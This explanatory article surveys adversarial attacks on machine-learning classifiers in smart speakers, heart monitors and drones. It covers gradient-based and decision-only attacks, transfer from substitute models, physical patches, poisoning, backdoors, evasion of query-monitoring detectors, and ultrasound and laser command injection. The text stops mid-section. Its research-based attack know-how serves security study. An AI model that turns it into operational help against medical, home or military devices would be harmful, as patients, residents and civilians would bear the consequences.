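# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning classifiers in home, hospital and military devices

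## How a networked device turns a signal into a decision

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning classifier is a deliberate attempt to make it give a wrong answer. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories. It might label a sound as the wake word or something else, a heart rhythm as normal or abnormal, or a patch of ground as holding a truck or not. Engineers build a machine-learning classifier from examples whose right answers they already know (the training data), rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. A computer adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until its answers mostly agree with the known ones. Such models now run in smart speakers, security cameras, heart monitors and drones, and people or other machines act on the results.

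A misclassification is any classifier output that does not match what is really there, whether the cause is a noisy room, a loose electrode, or a person who arranged the error. Knowing how a signal becomes a decision helps explain how someone could arrange such an error. The process is nearly the same in the three devices used as examples here: a smart speaker listening for its wake word, a heart monitor checking for an abnormal rhythm, and a drone searching for a truck.

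### From a physical quantity to an action

A sensor first turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. The speaker picks up small changes in air pressure, electrodes on the skin pick up a voltage of about a millivolt from the heart, and the drone's camera picks up light from the ground. The raw signal is usually too weak and noisy to use, so analogue circuits, which work on the continuous voltage, amplify and filter it before it is converted to numbers. *An Edge AI Approach for Low-Power, Real-Time Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Cinotti, Gragnaniello and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype heart monitor whose first chip multiplies the electrode voltage by about 160 and keeps only the part between 0.5 and 40 cycles per second. This range excludes slow drift, which is below it, and the hum of mains electricity, which is above it.

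A converter then digitises the signal by measuring the voltage at fixed intervals and recording each measurement as a number. The heart monitor stores 125 measurements a second. Speech changes much faster, so the "Hey Siri" detector that Apple described in 2017 takes 16,000 a second.

Preprocessing then reduces the data. Apple's software cuts the sound into frames of about a hundredth of a second and calculates how much energy each frame holds at each pitch. The heart monitor discards far more of its signal. It finds the sharp spike of each heartbeat and passes only the times between spikes to the model, because atrial fibrillation, the rhythm disorder it is meant to find, shows up as irregular timing. The model gets 100 intervals at once, which took 78 seconds to collect in the researchers' test. Using fewer intervals shortens the wait but lowers accuracy. The model classified 96.3% of test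 sequences correctly with 25 intervals and 98.0% with 100.

The model turns its input into a score for each category. The heart monitor's model is a small neural network, a stack of simple arithmetic layers, and takes 2.7 milliseconds to run. Drones often carry a detector from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a category and a confidence score.

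A spoken phrase is harder, because it unfolds over time. Apple's network takes in 0.2 seconds of sound at once and estimates which of about 20 speech sounds is present. A second calculation then checks whether the right sounds came in the right order:

F(i, t) = max[ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) ] + q(i, t)

F(i, t) is the running total for the i-th sound of the phrase at time t. The network's score for that sound is q(i, t), s(i) is a penalty for staying on the same sound, and m(i−1) is a penalty for moving on from the previous one. At each step, the formula takes the better-scoring option, staying or moving on, and adds q(i, t). The last sound's total is the score for the whole phrase, and it peaks just after somebody finishes saying "Hey Siri".

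Finally, the device compares the score with a threshold chosen by its makers and acts if the score is higher. An Echo speaker signals that it is recording and starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. The heart monitor opens a cellular connection and sends the suspicious stretch of signal to a doctor. The interceptor drone in *Project SCOUT* (2026), which chases other drones, uses the target's position in the image to steer. If the score is below the threshold, the device takes no action. The heart monitor also clears its memory and starts again, so nobody can later check what it missed.

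### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier makes a false accept when it reports something that is absent, and a false reject when it fails to report something that is present. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other. In this invented example, a drone's classifier has given eight patches of ground a score for "truck", and the last three columns show the result at three possible thresholds.

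| What is really there | Score | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on an open road | 0.96 | correct | correct | correct |
| Truck at the edge of a field | 0.88 | false reject | correct | correct |
| Bus | 0.81 | correct | false accept | false accept |
| Truck partly under trees | 0.67 | false reject | correct | correct |
| Shed with a flat roof | 0.58 | correct | correct | false accept |
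| Truck in deep shade | 0.44 | false reject | false reject | correct |
| Large boulder | 0.35 | correct | correct | false accept |
| Bare field | 0.04 | correct | correct | correct |
| **Errors** | | 3 false rejects | 1 of each | 3 false accepts |

No threshold gets every row right, because the bus scores higher than two of the trucks. Only a better model would help with that.

Real detectors behave the same way. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested two detectors on road scenes at confidence thresholds of 80% and 50%. The 50% threshold recovered pedestrians and vehicles that the 80% threshold had missed, but it also added errors, such as a car classified as a truck with 76% confidence. Some false detections scored high enough to pass even the 80% threshold, including a nonexistent pedestrian at 89% and a supposed object above a truck at 87%.

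Engineers can choose the threshold by capping the rate of false accepts, or false alarms, and then taking the value that gives the fewest false rejects. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026), a study of wake-word detection, sets the cap at half a false alarm per hour. Apple collected thousands of hours of recordings without the wake phrase to measure rates as low as one false alarm a week. Half an alarm per hour is 84 a week, but the study's test stream is unbroken speech. A device in a home would probably have fewer, since most kitchens are quiet for much of the day.

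Another method needs no examples of abnormal heartbeats. In *ArrythML*, Nagarajan and Polachan (2026) trained a model only on normal heartbeats, to compress each beat and then reconstruct it. A beat counts as abnormal if its reconstruction error exceeds the average for normal beats by more than one standard deviation, a measure of how widely those errors spread. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 16% of normal beats would exceed this threshold, so the rule may produce many false alarms. The model detected 84% of abnormal segments after the researchers had set aside ambiguous recordings.

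Even a low error rate can produce many errors when a device makes a decision every second. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so the 4.7% false-accept rate in *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) would produce about 4,700 false alarms daily. The paper estimates that waiting for five abnormal beats in a row would remove around 90% of them.

Engineers also ease this tradeoff by running a lenient classifier first and a strict one second. Apple's first network is tiny and runs all day on a low-power chip. When its score is high enough, it wakes the main processor, which checks the same sound with a larger network. SCOUT lowered its drone's threshold to 0.06 and got 30 false accepts in 1,827 frames. A later filter, which rejects detections with geometrically implausible positions, removed all 30.

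### When conditions differ from the training data

A model's measured error rates hold only for conditions like those of the test. Apple's first examples of "Hey Siri" came from people who said it while pressing the phone's button, with the microphone within arm's reach. The finished detector also had to work from across a room, so Apple made new recordings in kitchens, cars, bedrooms and restaurants. A difference between the conditions in training and those in use is called a distribution shift.

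It affects thresholds too. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) set a drone's threshold at one location to allow one false detection per image. At new locations, the same threshold produced as many as 3.08 per image. The heart monitor may have a similar problem that nobody has measured yet. Its data came from 23 people, and Cinotti and colleagues removed every rhythm except normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation before training. Patients can have other arrhythmias, and the team says it has not tested the monitor on patients who do.

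Distribution shift can occur without an attacker, whereas an adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it. Attackers often calculate which small changes move the score most, and they do not need to break into the device's software. In the table above, at a threshold of 0.60, an attacker could hide the truck under the trees from the classifier by lowering its score from 0.67 to 0.59.

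### Device, hub and cloud

A device can run its model itself, send the data to a more powerful machine nearby (a hub, such as a phone or a drone's ground station), or send it over the internet to a data centre (the cloud). An edge device runs the model on its own hardware, near the sensor. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) lists the advantages of this approach: quick decisions, more privacy, less data to transmit, and the ability to work offline.

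*Towards Family-Grouped Hierarchical Federated Learning on Sub-5KB Models* (2026) describes TinyML, the extreme case, as machine learning that uses less than a milliwatt of power on microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers inside appliances and wearables. People also apply the term to devices that use more power. The processor in Cinotti's heart monitor drew about 97 milliamps, which at a typical 3.3 volts is about 300 times the one-milliwatt limit. Memory is also limited. The model that Nagarajan and Polachan built takes up about 180 kilobytes.

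Processing data on the device is often worthwhile because radio transmission uses so much power. In the heart monitor, the chip that reads the electrodes draws about 0.1 milliamps, while the cellular modem averages 61 milliamps during a transmission and peaks above 400. An earlier version of the system sent its data to the cloud every two minutes, but the new one transmits only when its model classifies the signal as atrial fibrillation. Smart speakers also detect wake words on the device, because sending every sound in the house to a server would use more power and leave the owners with little privacy (*Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, 2025).

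Most products split the work between the device and a remote computer. After an Echo detects its wake word, a larger model in Amazon's cloud checks the same audio and ends the stream if it doesn't detect the word. The request itself also goes to the cloud. Some owners could keep their voice commands on the device until Amazon withdrew that option on March 28, 2025, as SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reported. On recent Apple hardware, the whole chain of wake-word checks runs locally. In the aerial search study, the drone's onboard computer does a first pass and sends cropped pieces of each image to a stronger model on the ground, at about 2.5 megabits per second for each drone.

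Some heart monitors implanted under the skin rely on a cloud model to screen their alerts. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) describes one made by Medtronic. In validation tests, the cloud model removed 88.2% of false alerts for atrial fibrillation and kept 99.2% of the true ones. However accurate the model is, an alert cannot reach the clinic while the monitor is disconnected. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026) followed 445 Scottish patients with implanted monitors, 104 of whom lost contact with remote monitoring from time to time.

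### What each error costs

In a home, a false reject usually means that someone has to repeat a sentence. It is more serious if the owner has set the speaker to detect smoke alarms or breaking glass. False accepts are mainly a privacy problem, because the speaker may send a private conversation to a company's servers. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), researchers played 134 hours of television to smart speakers and in some cases found nearly one false activation an hour. Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a lawsuit over recordings that followed false accepts, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing, and the deal still needed a judge's approval in January 2026. Apple had reached a similar $95 million settlement in December 2024.

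In a hospital, a false reject can leave a patient with a lethal rhythm and no alarm. False accepts can also lead to deaths. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2026) cites earlier studies that found nearly 90% of arrhythmia alarms in intensive care to be false, and staff who hear false alarms all day respond late or not at all. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue, and *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* cites more than 650 documented deaths from it.

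Outside the ward, needless alerts mostly take up staff time. Katapadi and colleagues, two of whom work for Medtronic, estimate that a clinic with 600 implanted monitors spends 956 hours a year on alerts that need no action, or 397 hours if the monitors have Medtronic's cloud filter. In the Scottish data, alerts that staff had to read fell from 4,261 to 2,509 in the year after the filter went live, but the filter suppressed only 1,007, so something else accounts for more than 700 of the drop. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* (2024) reports that a different algorithm removed 215 of 283 false alerts but also dismissed 7 of 516 real ones.

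Either error can kill in a war, since a drone that misses a truck may let ammunition reach the front, and one that mistakes a bus for a truck may lead to a strike on civilians. Much depends on whether a person checks the classifier's output before a weapon is used. If an operator checks every detection, false accepts first use up the operator's attention. At the aerial search study's rate of 0.64 false detections per image, a single drone would produce about 77 a minute, leaving the operator less than a second for each. Many would be repeat detections of the same object, so software that grouped them would help. An interceptor like SCOUT processes 48 images a second and steers by the result, too fast for anyone to check each one. A false target could draw it away from the perimeter it guards, and a missed one could fly past it. The right threshold also depends on the mission, and should be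 low for a search for a lost patrol but high for a strike near a town.

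## How small changes to an input make a classifier wrong

In the invented drone example, an attacker has to choose new values for thousands of pixels at once to hide the truck under the trees from the classifier. Random changes almost never work, so attackers treat the choice as an optimisation problem and solve it with the same calculus engineers use to train the model.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

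Training relies on a loss, a number that is small when the model's output agrees with the right answer and large when it doesn't. Engineers lower the loss by adjusting the numbers inside the model, called weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem in a form that is still standard:

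maximise L(x + d, y), with −e ≤ d(i) ≤ e for every i

Here x is the original input, y is its correct category, d is the change, L is the loss, and e is the most that any single pixel or sound sample can change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, e = 0.02 allows a change of 2% of the brightness range, which few people would notice. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a truck with a picture of a field. Even a limit of 0.5 is too loose, since it lets an attacker turn any picture uniformly grey.

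This version of the attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, and minimises the loss for that answer instead.

### One step along the gradient

For small changes, the loss rises or falls roughly in a straight line. Let g(i) be the gradient for input i, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as that input increases. Then:

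L(x + d, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g(1)d(1) + g(2)d(2) + … + g(n)d(n)

The attacker can maximise each term separately. Where g(i) is positive, the best choice is the largest increase allowed, and where it is negative, the largest decrease:

d(i) = e × sign(g(i))

The loss then rises by about e times the sum of the gradients' sizes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this attack the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because backpropagation, which calculates gradients during training, can find the gradient for every pixel in one pass.

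With e = 0.25, the method made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, so a stricter confidence threshold would have caught few of them. An e of 0.25 would be a large change in a photograph, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. Changing each pixel of one photograph by the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store changed a much larger network's answer.

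### Why many tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number, called a feature, by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 features, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a positive score means "truck". An image scores 1.5, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.02.

The attacker subtracts 0.02 from every feature with a positive weight and adds 0.02 to every feature with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. A thousand changes lower the score by 2.0, from 1.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer reports a truck.

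If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is 0.002 × √1,000, or about 0.06, which leaves the score between roughly 1.44 and 1.56. Random noise would have to shift the score about 24 times as far as it typically does to hide the truck, which in practice never happens. This is why a classifier can work well on grainy camera images and still fail when someone deliberately makes changes of the same size.

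The gap widens as the number of features grows, because the chosen shift grows in proportion to that number and the random one only with its square root. With 100,000 features and the same weights, the chosen shift would be 200 and the random one about 0.6. With 100 features, the number of heartbeat intervals that Cinotti's heart monitor takes in, the chosen shift would be only 0.2. Having few features may not protect a model, though, because it may give each one more weight.

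Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on that explanation. It divided the input space of several networks into regions within which the output is linear. An image and its gradient-sign version usually fell in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. The sum above, which is exact for a linear classifier, is therefore only a rough guide to a neural network, although the attack works on both.

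### Repeating the step

Because a neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = clip[ x(t) + a × sign(g(t)) ]

In this formula, x(t) is the image after t steps, g(t) is its gradient, and a is the step size. The clip operation limits each pixel's total change from its original value to at most e.

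Repeating the step makes an attack much more effective. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, using 1,000 images and limiting changes to about 6% of the brightness range. One step fooled the classifier on 49.2% of the images, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

The method is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change, but it seems to come close. For each of five images, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points within the limit, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They also trained networks on the altered images, a defence called adversarial training.

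### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

Both methods need the model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model completely. Makers of commercial devices rarely publish their models. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs or attack a similar model.

An attacker who can see the model's scores can change part of an input, check whether the score moved the right way, and keep the changes that helped. Many devices reveal only a decision, for example by lighting up or staying dark. Even that is enough. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, explain how an earlier attack called RayS works from decisions alone:

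1. It pushes every pixel in the same direction and searches for the smallest push that changes the decision.
2. It reverses the push on half of the pixels. If a smaller push now changes the decision, it keeps the reversal, and otherwise it undoes it.
3. It does the same with the other half, then with quarters, eighths and ever smaller blocks.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough queries, this search approaches the signs of the gradient, which are all the fast gradient sign method uses. The attacker doesn't need every sign, since in experiments the paper cites, the right signs for the top 20 to 30% of the gradients were enough to fool a model more than 70% of the time.

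The main drawback is the number of queries required. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes Boundary Attack, an early label-only method that starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original. Boundary Attack matched white-box attacks but needed so many queries that it was hardly practical. The attack by Liu and colleagues starts from a better guess and is meant to use fewer than 100 queries.

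A company that runs its model on a server can try to detect attacks by looking for long runs of nearly identical queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on small images and 45 on larger ones. But the attack by Liu and colleagues evaded Blacklight, an earlier detector of this type, every time. Consecutive frames from an ordinary camera also look nearly identical, and Blacklight could not distinguish them from an attack. If the model runs on the device, an attacker can buy the device and query it at home, where the company cannot monitor the queries.

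### Transfer from a substitute

Attackers can avoid most queries to a target model by building adversarial examples for another model and using them on the target. The tendency of such examples to work on models they were not made for is called transfer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes training a substitute model on about 2,000 inputs labeled by the target. The researchers could then use the substitute's gradients to make adversarial examples and try them on the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that a refined version with 800 queries made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of altered inputs.

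Transfer works best when the two models' gradients have the same signs, as they often do if the models learned similar things from similar data. The first of those two papers found fewer matching signs for the substitutes whose examples transferred badly. Differences in design also affect transfer. The 2026 benchmark that attacked ResNet-50 also tested the same altered images on other models, including VGG-16, which is of the same broad type (convolutional), and ViT, a vision transformer, which processes images quite differently.

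| Attack built on ResNet-50 | Fooled ResNet-50 | Fooled VGG-16 | Fooled ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| GRA, a variant designed to transfer | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

The ten-step attack is nearly perfect on ResNet-50, the model it was built for, but does worse than the one-step attack on the other two models, probably because it exploits quirks that only ResNet-50 has. GRA works almost as well on ResNet-50 and transfers far better. A low transfer rate for a basic attack is therefore weak evidence that a secret model is safe. The choice of substitute model also matters, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained models make especially good substitutes.

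### Surviving print, distance and angle

The attacks described so far alter the numbers that reach the model. An attacker who can only alter a real object has much less control, because the distance, angle and light keep changing, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register a 2% change.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a solution called Expectation Over Transformation. In place of the loss for one image, the attacker maximises the average loss over many simulated views:

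maximise the average of L(t(x + d), y) over many transformations t

Each transformation t rotates, resizes, brightens or otherwise alters the image as a real camera might. A change that raises the average has to work from many viewpoints, so it is more likely to work from a new one. The researchers also made solid objects that fooled classifiers from a wide range of angles.

Attackers usually also stop trying to keep the change faint. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that covers only part of the camera's view but can change that part by any amount. People can see the patch but may mistake it for graffiti or an advertisement.

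The best-known test of these ideas is the stop-sign experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The team photographed real signs from different distances and angles, added simulated variations, and optimised a single pattern over all the images. They restricted the pattern to a few areas of the sign and penalised colours that a printer would get wrong. They then put the resulting black and white stickers on a real stop sign.

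The researchers had built the target classifier themselves to recognise 17 kinds of American road sign. It mistook the stickered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign in photographs from all 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. The researchers then filmed the sign with a smartphone on a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 mph, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. Stickers made for a second classifier fooled it in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

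These were white-box attacks, and the team cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random crops, the success rates fell to about 70% and 60%. A real car also has to find the sign in a much larger scene, and a rebuttal soon appeared, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues responded with a version of the attack that fooled a YOLO detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's sign reader on the road.

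### What later physical tests found

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks, including the sticker method, and tried them on four recent car models from leading brands. Out of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, and both affected stop-sign detection on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

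This may be partly because three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for as little as a second. The memory lasted until the car had driven past the sign's position, even when the researchers had hidden the sign for a full minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign only has to work once.

Suppose a car gets 20 independent chances to recognise a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time would hide it throughout only 12% of approaches, while a fake sign that fools the car 10% of the time would succeed at least once in 88% of them. Successive frames look alike, so the real gap is probably smaller, but it should still favour fakes. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to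 make pictures that pass for logos or graffiti but register as road signs. They succeeded in 97% of tests on the sign readers of two commercial cars. The failures of 2024 therefore don't show that production cars are safe from this kind of attack.

Distance and angle still matter a great deal. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) stuck printed patches on seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 300 photographs of each. Although they had full knowledge of the classifier, the patches worked in only 45.26% of the photographs.

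| Distance from the patch | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 metres | 24.70% | 20.24% | not reported |

Apart from the 66.89%, the table suggests that a patch works best near the viewpoint it was designed for. With only seven objects, one that is easy to disguise could account for the exception. Patches worn on clothing also have a short range. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), 24-centimetre patches hid people best at 1 to 1.5 metres, which might be enough for a doorbell camera but not for one on a tall pole.

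Simulations can be badly wrong about how well an attack works in the real world. Yuan and Zhang also tried the common shortcut of pasting the patch into an image and warping it to match the viewpoint. For close, steep views, this predicted a success rate of 59.85%, but the real rate was 0.19%. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display that fooled a classifier on a stop sign in simulation. In front of a real stop sign, it failed on every image, largely because the camera recorded the sign's red differently from the simulation. The display did work in most tests on a real 30 km/h sign.

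Even a successful attack on the classifier may not change what the machine does. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried patches meant to make an autonomous car detect a stop sign. In several tests the model detected one much of the time, but the car kept driving, and the researchers could not yet explain why. An attack's success rate against a classifier is therefore weak evidence of how the whole device will behave, unless the device acts on single detections.

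### Poisoning, backdoors and model theft

All of these are evasion attacks, which target a finished model through its inputs. For example, a burglar might wear a patch that keeps a home camera from detecting a person. The camera's model doesn't change, and it works normally once the patch is gone. Attackers can also interfere before the model is finished or target the model itself. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists eight kinds of attack on vehicle vision systems, including evasion.

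Poisoning corrupts a model's training data or training process. Suppose the maker of a smart speaker retrains its wake-word detector on recordings that customers have reported as false accepts, meaning the speaker woke when nobody had said the wake word. An attacker with many accounts could report recordings that do contain the wake word. Retraining would then push the model to score the genuine phrase lower, and after the next update every speaker might start to miss it. The attacker never needs to go near the victims' homes, but has to act before training ends and can't be sure how much the corrupted data will affect the model.

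A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by altering the model's weights directly. For example, a dishonest supplier could train a drone's detector on extra pictures of trucks with an orange square on the roof, all labelled as bare ground. The detector would miss any truck with the square but find ordinary trucks as well as before, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. An adversarial patch could look much the same from the air, but it exploits a weakness that training left by accident rather than one that somebody planted.

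Model theft copies a model without changing it. Someone who buys a heart monitor might read the model out of its memory, or query it and train an imitation on the answers. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on models that run on users' own devices. About a quarter of the papers on attacks dealt with theft of intellectual property, and about a third with adversarial inputs. Theft can help an attacker make adversarial inputs, because someone with an exact copy of the heart monitor's model can calculate its gradients without further queries or a substitute model.

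## How signals can deceive the sensor itself

An attacker can also cause a wrong answer by sending a false signal to the sensor, without copying the model, querying it or knowing anything about it. This is one of three types of attack, which differ in what the attacker changes.

| What the attacker changes | Example | What the sensor does |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Stickers on a stop sign | Records the stickers accurately |
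| The measurement | A laser that a microphone registers as speech | Reports a sound that nobody made |
| The data after measurement | An altered hospital scan or heart rate | Records accurately, but somebody edits the record |

In sensor deception, attackers change a sensor's measurement with light, sound, heat or radio waves. Similar equipment can change either the object or the measurement. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) used a board of warm bulbs to hide people from a detector. This attack changed the object, because the thermal camera recorded the bulbs' heat accurately. The survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) reports that the board cost $5 and caused a 34.5% loss of average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections. A hotter lamp can change the measurement by making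 the camera darken everyone else in the picture.

### Why a more robust model is not a cure

Adversarial training assumes that an input began as an accurate reading, which somebody then changed slightly. But if an attacker uses a laser to play "OK Google, open the garage door" into a smart speaker, the speech recogniser receives an ordinary recording of the request and transcribes it correctly, even though nobody in the room spoke. A model that rejected this recording would probably reject the owner's spoken requests too.

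In *Ghost Talk* (2013), Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues made an implantable defibrillator deliver a shock in a bench test by inducing a false signal in its leads. The signal came from a recording of a real patient's ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, so a detector that rejected it would also miss the rhythm in a patient who needed the shock.

Some false readings contain traces that a separate detector could find, and a second sensor of a different kind may give a reading that conflicts with the false one. Both defenses have to be added to the device, because making the original classifier more robust does not provide them. A more robust classifier can still help a little when an attack only degrades the signal.

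### Speech carried on ultrasound

People cannot hear sound above about 20,000 cycles per second (20 kHz), and a microphone meant for speech should not record it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, nevertheless controlled voice assistants with commands sent entirely as ultrasound. They took a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, and varied its loudness in step with the speech, much as an AM radio station varies its radio wave. If m(t) is the speech and f is the carrier's frequency, the transmitted sound is:

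s(t) = [1 + m(t)] × cos(2πft)

An ideal microphone would output an exact copy of this sound, and the filter after it would remove the whole signal. Real microphones and amplifiers also add a small amount of the signal's square:

output = A × s(t) + B × s(t)²

Squaring a cosine gives a constant plus a cosine at twice the frequency, so the last term becomes:

B × s(t)² = B × [½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²] + ultrasound near 2f

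The filter removes the ultrasound but keeps B × m(t), which is speech at audible frequencies. The ½ is a constant voltage that carries no sound, and ½m(t)² is distortion. For example, a 2 kHz tone on a 25 kHz carrier travels through the air as ultrasound at 23, 25 and 27 kHz. Squaring produces tones at the differences between those frequencies, so the microphone outputs the original 2 kHz tone and a 4 kHz tone a quarter as strong.

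The team tried the attack on 16 models of device running seven speech-recognition systems. It worked on nearly all of them, and an attempt counted as a success only if the device got every word right. The maximum range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres, and was 165 centimetres for an Amazon Echo. These tests used a laboratory signal generator, a power amplifier and a high-quality ultrasonic speaker. A portable version, made from a phone and extra parts costing less than $3, worked from up to 27 centimetres away. Noise made longer commands unreliable. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, but only 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise.

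The range depended heavily on the microphone hardware. Siri accepted commands from 175 centimetres away on an iPhone 4s but from only 4 centimetres on an iPhone 6s. Attackers cannot simply turn up the volume, because the loudspeaker also squares the signal, which makes the command audible. Splitting the signal among many speakers reduces the audible sound, and *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) gives a range of 7.6 metres for one such array. A parallel study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reported success rates of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Echo at 2 metres.

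The recovered speech differs from real speech, mainly between 500 and 1,000 Hz. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten recordings to detect the difference, and it labelled all 14 test recordings correctly. The test was very small, and every voice came from one of two speech synthesisers.

### Laser light that microphones register as sound

Ultrasound weakens quickly in air and barely passes through windows. Light has neither problem, and in *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found that the miniature microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to it. They varied a laser's brightness in step with a recorded command and aimed the beam at the microphone's opening.

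The light causes a small current in the microphone's chip, which the circuit treats as a signal from the diaphragm, the thin membrane that sound normally moves. The light also acts on the diaphragm itself, probably by making it vibrate. When the researchers covered the chip with opaque epoxy, light aimed at the chip no longer had any effect, but light aimed at the diaphragm still did.

They tested 17 voice-controlled products, including these five:

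| Device | Minimum power at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | at least 110 m | at least 50 m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | at least 110 m | at least 50 m |
| Echo | 25 mW | too weak | at least 50 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | too weak | 10 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | too weak | 5 m |

The 110-metre and 50-metre limits were the lengths of the corridors. Five milliwatts is the legal limit for a consumer laser pointer in the United States, but some pointers the researchers bought that were labelled 5 milliwatts emitted as much as 1 watt. For the long-range tests, they added a telephoto lens and a tripod and aimed the laser by hand.

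The paper gives no percentage success rates. The researchers used a strict standard, counting an attack only if the device recognised the test commands, normally four, three times in a row. However, the attacker has to aim well and needs a clear view of the microphone, possibly through a closed window. The phone figures also depend on having the right voice, because the researchers had set up each phone to recognise the speaker in their recordings. Smart speakers accept any voice by default.

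### Sound that drives a motion sensor

An accelerometer, the motion sensor in phones and fitness trackers, contains a tiny mass on springs. Movement shifts the mass, and the sensor converts this shift into a reading. Sound also shifts the mass, most strongly at the resonant frequency, where the mass swings most easily. The resulting false signal swings equally in both directions thousands of times a second, so a well-designed sensor filters it out.

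Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, identified two design flaws that turn this vibration into a steady false acceleration:

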